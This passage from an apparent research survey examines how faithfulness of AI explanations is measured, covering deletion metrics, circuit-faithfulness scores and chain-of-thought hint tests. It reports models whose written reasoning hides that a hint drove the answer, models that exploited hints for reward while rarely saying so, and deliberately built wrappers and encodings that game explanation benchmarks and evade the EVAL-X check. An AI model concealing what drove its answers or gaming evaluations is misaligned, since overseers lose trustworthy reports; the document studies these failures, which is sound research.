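| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random highlights | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score for classifying full reviews stayed at 92.4 throughout. (F1 combines the rates of missed and false positives, and 100 is perfect.) Random highlights on the wrapped classifier scored far above LIME on the original one, even though random highlights use no information about the classifier.

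Hsia and colleagues print identical figures for random highlights on BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The pattern doesn't depend on that row, since the scores for random highlights also rose from 0.04 to 0.91 on a fact-checking dataset and from 0.10 to 0.75 on a reading test. The case detector was right 85% to 94% of the time on film reviews. On some other datasets it occasionally misclassified full texts as altered, which lowered the F1 score by up to 1.5 points. Sufficiency improved much less than comprehensiveness, by 0.05 on average for film reviews. The highlighted words alone gave the original classifier a confidence of 85.8%, which left little room for a gain.

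The experiment shows that comprehensiveness can rise greatly while the explanations and the model's outputs on normal text stay the same. The score therefore depends heavily on how a model treats fragments that no user would submit. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks, because working to raise a benchmark score should bring real improvement.

The wrapper changes the classifier, not the explanation method, and somebody has to build it deliberately, so it does not prove that published explanation methods cheat. A team that submits only an explanation method, to be tested on a fixed model that others supply, cannot use it. The danger is greater when the same team supplies both the model and the explanations. In that case, scores can also shift without any intention to cheat, because ordinary training choices affect how a model handles fragments. For example,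 when Hase and colleagues trained models with gaps in the input, comprehensiveness scores fell sharply while accuracy barely changed.

### Highlights that encode the answer

Some systems train two networks together. A selector picks a few parts of the input, and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. The selection looks faithful by construction, because the predictor receives nothing else. However, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that one such system, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had identified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. For example, a pixel in one place could mean "3" and a pixel in another could mean "7". Jethani and colleagues point out that retraining a model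 on the selections doesn't protect against this, because the new model can learn the same code.

Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator trained on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. It isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected. The evaluator then predicts the label from the highlighted parts. If it does much worse than the original system, the highlights probably encode the answer instead of giving evidence for it.

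Hsia and colleagues got around this check by encoding the classifier's prediction in highlights that the evaluator could already decode. Their first scheme used only the classifier's prediction for a film review. If the prediction was "positive", they highlighted the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews in the training data. The evaluator associates the same words with positive reviews, so it recovers the prediction. It was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted tokens and 92.4% with 100, against 92.5% for the original classifier. With one token it was right only 61.5% of the time, so EVAL-X does detect the one-token version. Hsia and colleagues set the detection threshold at a 10% drop, and a stricter threshold would have detected the ten-token version too.

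In the second scheme, they picked words by testing which ones led the evaluator to the desired label. Someone with access to the evaluator can match the classifier's accuracy exactly with one word per review. Without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their majority prediction, which brought the real evaluator to 91% with 100 tokens.

The word-frequency scheme shows most clearly that EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words are good evidence for the label in the data. If a film review contains "superb" and "wonderful" but the classifier uses only the star rating, EVAL-X would still give a good score to an explanation that highlights the two adjectives. Jethani and colleagues were concerned largely with finding evidence for the label, and their evaluator does that job better than a jointly trained predictor, but it can't establish that a particular classifier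 used the evidence.

### Metrics that resemble the methods they score

High scores can also arise less deliberately, because deletion tests favor methods that themselves work by deleting words, such as greedy deletion. LIME also removes words, in random sets, and in *ERASER* it had the best comprehensiveness score on six of the seven datasets.

A method can also search directly for the highlighting that scores highest. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search used those runs to try random highlightings, then kept the one that scored best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, although it chose highlightings using only the metric itself. A search that improved a highlighting step by step did even better.

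Madsen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their score is 0 for random highlights and 100 for a method if masking the first few words it picks lowers the model's performance as far as masking every word does. On short film reviews, simple gradients scored 40, masking each word in turn scored 171, and a search for the best order of masking scored 187. Scores can exceed 100 because masking the right words can push the model towards the wrong label.

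But these figures exaggerate the advantage of masking. The version of masking that scored 171 distinguishes words that support the label from words that oppose it, and the gradient version doesn't. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the direction of each word's effect, masking scored only 55. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over steps from a blank input to the real one, scored 106 with directions. On a synthetic question-answering task, integrated gradients and masking words in turn both scored 136. So a method probably benefits from resembling the metric, but the benefit varies between datasets.

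Whether this is an unfair advantage depends on the claim being tested. If "important" simply means that removing a word lowers the model's confidence, searching for the largest drop is the right way to find important words. Madsen and colleagues present being able to optimise explanations for the metric as a benefit of their models, and Hase and colleagues recommend doing so on models trained on inputs with gaps. If the claim is about how the model processes the intact text, a search may instead find words whose removal happens to break the model.

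The BoolQ results hint that random search was exploiting text unfamiliar to the model. It beat LIME on comprehensiveness by 55.8 to 52.0 on ordinary models, but LIME led by 36.3 to 31.6 on models trained with gaps, for which broken text is less unfamiliar. The confidence intervals overlap, so I wouldn't put much weight on the reversal. A method that resembles the metric may still deserve its score, since greedy deletion also did well at finding the planted words in *Data Staining*.

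### Random highlights and a second way to remove words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and compares each explanation with random highlights of the same size. Testing the random highlights damages the text just as much, so any advantage the explanation has over them is harder to attribute to the damage.

Their test keeps the highlighted 20% of tokens, removes the rest, and calculates how much of the model's confidence survives:

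retained share = (confidence on highlights − confidence on empty text) / (confidence on full text − confidence on empty text)

In one example, a model is 0.78 confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. Its confidence is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The retained share is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An uninformative explanation should win about half the time.

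Basu and Chakraborty also remove words in two ways. They either delete them or replace them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away a label. The second method, retrieval infill, keeps the text at its normal length, but the result is still not a natural sentence, and some label-revealing words may get through the filter.

They tested attention and gradient explanations for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, which makes 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. In one case, a gradient method chose the word "a" in the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" review and lost to all 50 random sets. Raw scores would not have shown this, since even a bad highlight can retain some confidence.

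These 18 combinations, nearly a third of the total, showed no advantage over random highlights. Basu and Chakraborty call them "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random, but that is too strong for many of them. Sixteen of the win rates lie between 40% and 50%. Nine are within five points of 50%, which is less than the margin of error Basu and Chakraborty give for a win rate of 34.2% in another experiment.

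The lowest of the 18, at 29.5%, came from GPT-2 on e-SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a separate test of different prompts, GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these three-way questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Rewording the prompt also moved the win rate of its gradient explanations from 14.7% to 68.6%. A benchmark that reports one prompt per model could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation method, depending on the prompt.

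The choice between deletion and infill usually mattered little on short texts, where the median difference was 1.7 points, but it occasionally reversed the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. Gradients stayed near 83% with both, so attention did slightly better than gradients with deletion and much worse with infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, attention scored about 77% either way. Switching between deletion and infill moved five of the 28 combinations that used attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as uncertainty about the explanation.

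They also compared their test with comprehensiveness and sufficiency on 120 combinations of newer models, tasks and metrics, removing sentences of written reasoning instead of single words. The two approaches disagreed in 44% of the comparisons, and in 92% of the disagreements the *ERASER* metric gave the favourable verdict. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a common-sense quiz, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost any sentences hurt the output, so the high raw score was weak evidence of which sentences mattered. The 44% figure depends on the thresholds for a favourable verdict, here 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate.

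Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that people would find plausible did well on their test. For three models on e-SNLI, they measured the correlation between each explanation's win rate and its overlap with words that human annotators had marked. All the correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, and it covered a single dataset, so a weak relationship remains possible. A strong one looks unlikely on e-SNLI, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgments out of faithfulness tests.

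Random highlights control for the size of an explanation. Checking whether the explanation depends on what the model learned requires a different control, which is to explain a model with randomised weights. A win rate also does not give the test's diagnosticity, the probability that the test ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Basu and Chakraborty call what they measure behavioural faithfulness, because their test, like the others in this section, uses only the model's output.

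## Scoring circuits by intervening inside the model

A test of a circuit intervenes inside the model, whereas the tests for highlighted words change only the input. Researchers keep the circuit running, replace every signal from the rest of the model, and compare the output with the intact model's. But the test still compares only outputs, so a circuit can pass it without being the one the model normally uses.

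### The indirect-object task

Much of this research relies on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, sorted the 26 attention heads of their GPT-2 circuit into seven classes. Name-mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's name, which would be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, is complete and contains nothing unnecessary. The results supported their account but also pointed to gaps in it.

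The task is convenient because the answer is a single word and evaluators can vary the names, places and sentence patterns freely. GPT-2 small sometimes gets it wrong, with an accuracy of 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) and 92% on another version of the task. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Normalised faithfulness

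A language model gives each possible next word a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. For the IOI task, the usual measure m is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 4.0 makes "Mary" about 55 times as likely as "John".

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score a circuit by how much of this difference it recovers:

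f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit under test. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract the empty circuit's value, which would give 3.3/4.0, or 82.5%. With that ratio, the empty circuit would get 0.5/4.0, or 12.5%.

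A circuit with m = 4.7 gets f = 1.2. A circuit can score higher than the full model because some components make the right answer less likely, and leaving them out raises m. Whether 1.2 is better than 0.8 depends on the purpose of the circuit. Someone looking for the parts that help the model find "Mary" may prefer 1.2. But if the circuit is meant to copy the model's behaviour, the two scores are equally good, because both are 0.2 away from 1.

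### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) partly because earlier papers had mixed these two purposes under the name "faithfulness". Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement signals. Developers can tune their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that are missing from the public data.

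The benchmark scores methods, which usually rank a model's connections by importance and can therefore produce a circuit of any size. A score based on one circuit would depend on where the ranking is cut off. Faithfulness is also easier to achieve with a large circuit, and the whole model trivially gets f = 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plot it as a curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best.

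Suppose that for one method, f is 0.8 for circuits with up to 50% of the connections, then rises in a straight line to 1. Its CPR is 0.85 and its CMD is 0.15. For a second method, f is 1.2 up to 50%, then falls in a straight line to 1. Its CPR is much better, at 1.15, but its CMD is also 0.15.

Averaging over sizes removes one arbitrary choice, but it gives the small circuits that a person could hope to study little influence on either metric. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the connections, yet they cover only a tenth of the range being averaged. Half of that range lies between 50% and 100%. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores that random circuits get on GPT-2.

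Mueller and colleagues intend CMD for people who want to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance. For CMD, they rank components by the size of their effect and ignore its direction, so a strongly harmful head goes into the circuit. CMD would unfairly penalise a method that ranked components from most helpful to most harmful. If the method correctly identified a head that works against "Mary" and left it out, f might rise to 1.2, and CMD would count the excess as an error.

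Ignoring the direction also has a drawback, because a method gets no credit in CMD for telling helpful components from harmful ones. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one reason why its method, GIM, led clearly on CPR but only matched an earlier method on CMD. The paper calls GIM "more faithful" because of its CPR, which reached 3.54 for one model on IOI. But circuits with scores that high favour the right name far more strongly than the model does, so they are poor copies of the model, even though they may be good collections of helpful components.

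Averaging gives CMD another weakness. A circuit that misses one helpful head and one equally harmful head can still get f = 1, because the two errors cancel.

### When the search and the score use the same replacement

A circuit-finding method has an advantage if it resembles the metric, as with deletion tests for highlighted words. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate what would happen if each connection carried its signal from another prompt, or an average signal. MIB scores circuits by replacing signals with those from the partner prompt. On GPT-2 and the IOI task, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its search also used partner prompts, and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this difference.

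They also trained one small model to contain a known IOI circuit, as in InterpBench, and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. EAP had an AUROC of 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with partner prompts. The difference is small and comes from a single model, so it doesn't show that averages are better, but it suggests that much of the large gap in CMD came from matching the scoring procedure.

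Measuring each connection's effect exactly, instead of estimating it, doesn't guarantee a good circuit either. The exact method had the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02, but its CMD on Qwen 2.5 was 0.49. Because the method is slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. Another possible reason is that it tests one connection at a time, and components can compensate for each other.

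Edin and colleagues give an example from inside an attention head. Suppose the head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes the first position's score, the head shifts its weight to the second position and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also changes nothing, but removing both brings the output to 0. In a test that removes one score at a time, both positions would therefore appear unimportant, even though either one is enough to keep the output at 1. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

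### How the experimenter's choices change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders made the dependence on replacement rules clear in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They listed six choices that an experimenter makes when testing a circuit, and found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

| Choice | Some of the options | Original IOI test |
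|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons | Attention heads |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, or one connection | Whole output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, the value on another prompt | Average |
| Positions in the text | All, or only those the circuit names | Only those named |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in an altered one | Destroy |
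| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit, or outside it | Outside |

Replacing a component's whole output changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing one connection changes only what a single later component receives. The IOI circuit is a list of connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing whole outputs and reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference.

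When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the score rose substantially. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did making replacements at every position in the text. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100%. The test that best matches the original claim replaces individual connections at the named positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such results would have made the original team much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

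Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affects the score. Suppose that on one prompt the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit has 3.0, while on another the model has 0.5 and the circuit has 1.5. The model and the circuit both average 2.25 across the two prompts, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

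The circuit's scores also varied widely between individual prompts, even leaving aside a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The order of the names also affected the score. When John is the giver, the circuit scored higher on sentences that open with "John and Mary" than on those that open with "Mary and John".

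*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. A circuit that EAP found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on two-person sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single replacement rule is correct, because the rule partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any signal that a name should come next, so a circuit that still performs the task must include the mechanism that produces this signal. Replacing the component's output with an average over similar sentences preserves the signal, because it is the same in all of them, and the circuit only has to choose between the names.

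The same ambiguity affects compiled models, where the evaluator knows the whole program. In the model that reports what fraction of the letters are "x", one connection carries only the position of each letter to an attention head. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so replacing the connection's signal with the one from another input of that length changes nothing, and by that test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so under that rule the connection does belong.

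An earlier study had scored three circuit-finding methods on this model against the reference answer for zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues switched to the reference answer for resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

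If different replacement rules only moved all scores up or down together, evaluators could still use them to rank circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the rankings are reliable. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model, and gave each circuit two scores:

- F, the validation faithfulness, compares the circuit's output probabilities with the intact model's on 100 prompts. It is the negative of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so higher is better.
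- Q, the held-out agreement, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit and the intact model agree, including the model's mistakes. Q always uses resampling, with replacement signals from three other prompts in turn.

A pair is misranked if one circuit has the higher Q and the other has the higher F. Four of the fourteen tasks have published circuits in models trained on ordinary data: IOI, completing a Python docstring, forming an acronym, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a year that must be later than a given one. For Greater-Than, Q counts answers that satisfy this rule rather than answers that agree with the model's. The other ten tasks use InterpBench models with known circuits.

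In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves by replacing some components or connections of a reference circuit with others from outside it, so the results could not be due to a faulty circuit-finding method. With resampling for both scores, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four published-circuit tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. When they computed F with zero ablation instead, the rate for Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q 25.5 points lower on average.

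Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. On IOI, it misranked 3.9% of the comparisons between the published circuit and an edited one, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods, each run 30 times per task with different prompts. For the four tasks with published circuits, the table shows the share of same-method circuit pairs that were misranked.

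| Method | How it chooses connections | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each effect from one gradient | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several steps | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | Tests connections in turn and removes the unimportant ones | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

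With resampling, the rates ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%. On the InterpBench tasks they were lower, at 2.5% to 16.2%. Geng and colleagues conclude that better search methods won't be enough, because the score may lead researchers to reject the better circuit even after a method has found it.

### How much the misrankings prove

This conclusion depends on whether the circuit with the higher Q really is better, and F and Q would sometimes disagree even if neither metric were flawed. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit is almost identical to the model, with a KL divergence of 0.0008, but it loses a point in Q because its top answer is different. The second has a KL divergence of 0.80 and keeps the point. Most people would call the first circuit more faithful, and it also ranks higher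 on F.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer while a larger change elsewhere may not. They reply that the practical question is whether F leads to circuits with substantially worse behaviour. They also repeated the analysis with two other scores, one based on differences in logits and the other on differences in probabilities. For discovered circuits on the published-circuit tasks, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs under resampling, against 18.0% for KL divergence, so the problem is not peculiar to KL divergence. But both scores also measure degrees of preference, so they have the same mismatch with a count of answers.

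The losses under resampling are fairly mild by the paper's own standard of a substantial loss. Among the 959 misranked pairs of discovered circuits on these tasks, the median loss in Q was 0.67 points. Three of the four tasks have one answer per prompt, so Q is based on 300 answers and 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Only 36 of the misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more, which is about one in 150 of all the pairs compared. The proportion was almost the same for the edited circuits. F and Q use different prompts, and a pair counts as misranked however small the gap, so some of the misrankings probably reflect which sentences happened to be in each set.

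Of the 5,316 pairs of discovered circuits on these tasks, 822 had equal Q and couldn't count as misranked. F misranked 21% of the rest, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Geng and colleagues blame misranking on what they call context distortion, in which the components inside a circuit receive unfamiliar signals from outside it and so compute something different from usual. Q also replaces the outside signals, through resampling, so if the distortion makes F unreliable, it may affect Q too.

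Geng and colleagues defend Q by testing it on circuits that other evidence supports. The known InterpBench circuits have a Q of 97% to 100%, and the published IOI circuit has 99%. Q also falls as they replace more of a reference circuit, for instance to 66% on IOI after they swap a fifth of the connections. But the published docstring circuit has a Q of only 34%, so the high values for the other circuits don't show that Q is reliable on every task. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and they limit their claim to behaviour.

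The case against zero ablation is much stronger, because the known circuits provide a check that doesn't depend on Q alone. On one InterpBench task, F with zero ablation misranked the known circuit and an edited copy in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. Over all ten tasks, the misranking rate for such comparisons was 30% with zero ablation but under 3% with resampling, and none of the resampling cases lost as much as 5 points. This fits the example of the compiled model, in which zero ablation destroys constant information that the known circuit isn't meant to supply.

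### Restoring the original signals

To test context distortion directly, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs of circuits that F misranked on both sets of prompts and in which the loss in Q was at least 0.5 points. This excluded many of the reversals that chance could explain. They then changed some of the replacements back to the intact model's signals, left both circuits unchanged, and recomputed F.

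For each pair, they tried ten selections of signals at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair only if it reversed the ranking on the first set of prompts and again on the second. They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. For 60 pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and it typically consisted of the signals entering a single component.

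The signals around a circuit can therefore determine which of two circuits scores higher, even when those signals come from real prompts. The 96% figure is less informative about how often distortion causes misranking. Each pair had up to 50 chances to be repaired, a repair only required the two scores to change places, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show that the rankings are fragile, but not that the original signals tend to correct them.

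Restoration can't simply replace the usual test either. Geng and colleagues warn that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit would not have computed itself. In the IOI task, a restored signal might already contain the name "Mary", so a circuit that merely passed it on would look faithful.

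## Testing whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Circuit tests need access to a model's internal signals, whereas most tests of written reasoning need only the model's text. Some of these text-based tests change the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, while others edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The same reasoning can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

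### The hint test, step by step

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian", but switches to "Hohokam" when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks that is the answer. In one response, the model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it asserts that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and never mentions the professor.

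Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, turned this into a large experiment with the following steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and now matches the hint.
4. Have a grader decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Because the reference answer comes from an intervention, the evaluator can be fairly sure the hint mattered without understanding how the model works. Young points out that errors in the question set's answer key don't affect the result, because the test doesn't measure whether the model was right.

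Some switches happen by chance, so there is no influence to acknowledge. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers around 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small differences in the prompt, compared with around 10% to 30% with an added cue. If a share s of hinted runs switch to the hinted answer, and a share c would have done so without the hint, then c/s of the switches are accidental. The maximum acknowledgement rate is therefore about 1 − c/s, and dividing the observed rate by this maximum gives a rough correction.

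Young's rates don't include such a correction, but his counts can be used to estimate how large it could be. One of his hints added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. If all of these were accidents and the other hints had accidental switches at the same rate, the correction would matter most for hints that were followed by few switches. A hint claiming that the model had chosen the target in an earlier conversation was followed by a switch in 10.9% of runs. Up to 29% of those switches could be accidents, and excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%. For a hint that quoted a stolen answer key, which was followed by a switch in 54% of runs, the rate would rise only from 79.4% to 84%.

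Evaluators can also design the test so that fewer answers match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also keeps only questions the model first answered correctly and gives only wrong hints, so the model's own errors are less likely to explain a switch to the hinted answer.

The acknowledgement rate does not penalise false claims, so a model that claimed to follow every hint would score 100% even if half of those claims were false. Chua and Evans therefore also report an F1 score, which penalises both false claims and omissions.

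### From biased examples to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They added biasing features to the prompt, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always listed in the same position. Models often gave the answer the bias favoured, while their written reasoning justified it on other grounds.

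*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised biased worked examples as artificial. In its tests on questions about images, biases had large effects on the accuracy of reasoning models even when the prompt contained no such examples. Adding biased examples didn't make the models mention the bias more often.

Chua and Evans applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of switched cases, while the ordinary DeepSeek model did so in 7%. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When black squares marked the right answers in the examples and marked a possibly wrong option in the question, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you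 sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the same study, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. Researchers have widely cited the 25% and 39% figures as evidence that written reasoning is unreliable.

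### Three graders on the same cases

Each of these percentages also depends on who or what decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested this by giving the same 10,276 switched cases to three graders. The cases came from 12 openly available reasoning models answering 498 MMLU and GPQA questions with five types of written hint.

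The first grader searched the reasoning for 38 keyword patterns, such as a phrase about what the professor suggested, and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The second accepted every keyword match and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. This raised the rate to 82.6%. The third grader, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, judged every case by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

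| Hint | Switched cases | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a Stanford professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency: the model supposedly chose it before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata: tags in the prompt give it as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader: the marking program expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
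| Unethical: it comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

The table omits the keyword-only grader because Young's figures for it are inconsistent. His rates for the five hints imply an overall rate of 81.9%, but his rates for the 12 models imply 74.4%, which is the overall rate he reports. At least one of the two sets must be wrong. His figures for the other two graders are consistent.

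The sycophancy row shows how a test can look saturated when the grader is lenient. The keywords and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, but Sonnet rejected 883 of these, or 45%, and accepted only two that they had rejected. The kappa of 0.06 means the two graders agreed barely more often than expected by chance. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, Sonnet found an acknowledgement in only 24.2% of the sycophancy cases. A developer who saw only the 97.3% figure, which leaves little room for models to improve or differ, might conclude that reasoning models almost always disclose an expert's influence and move on to another test.

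The grader also affects how well the test separates models when all the hints are combined. The best and fifth-best models are 4.2 points apart when graded by keywords plus panel and 15.1 points apart when graded by Sonnet. Calculated with the average of 856 cases per model, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is 0.43 for keywords plus panel and 0.09 for Sonnet.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

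Young explains the disagreement with a typical response to a professor hint. The model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has carefully analysed the chemistry, and that it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the response mentions the professor. Sonnet grades for dependence, which requires the text to present the hint as a reason for the answer. It does not count this response because the professor is mentioned only in passing, next to an analysis that supposedly settled the question.

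Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't say which grader is right. For faithfulness, though, the better criterion seems to be whether the text admits that the answer depended on the hint. The case is in the test only because the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion. Unless the switch happened by chance, a text that claims to have reached B independently is wrong about what happened, even if it mentions the professor. The mention is still useful because it shows readers that the hint was available.

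Dependence is harder to grade consistently. In one metadata case, the model wrote only that D fits "the expected format". Sonnet interpreted this as a reference to the hidden answer key, but the keyword search did not flag it. Another reader could easily agree with the keyword search. Young has no human labels to settle such cases, so the study measures how much the graders disagree but not how often each is wrong.

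Much of the gap probably comes from the keyword stage. The panel had the same instructions as Sonnet to look for dependence, but it received only cases without a keyword. It also received only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning. The model with the longest reasoning had a median length of 3,818 tokens, which is usually well over 10,000 characters of English. The panel would therefore have missed acknowledgements near the end.

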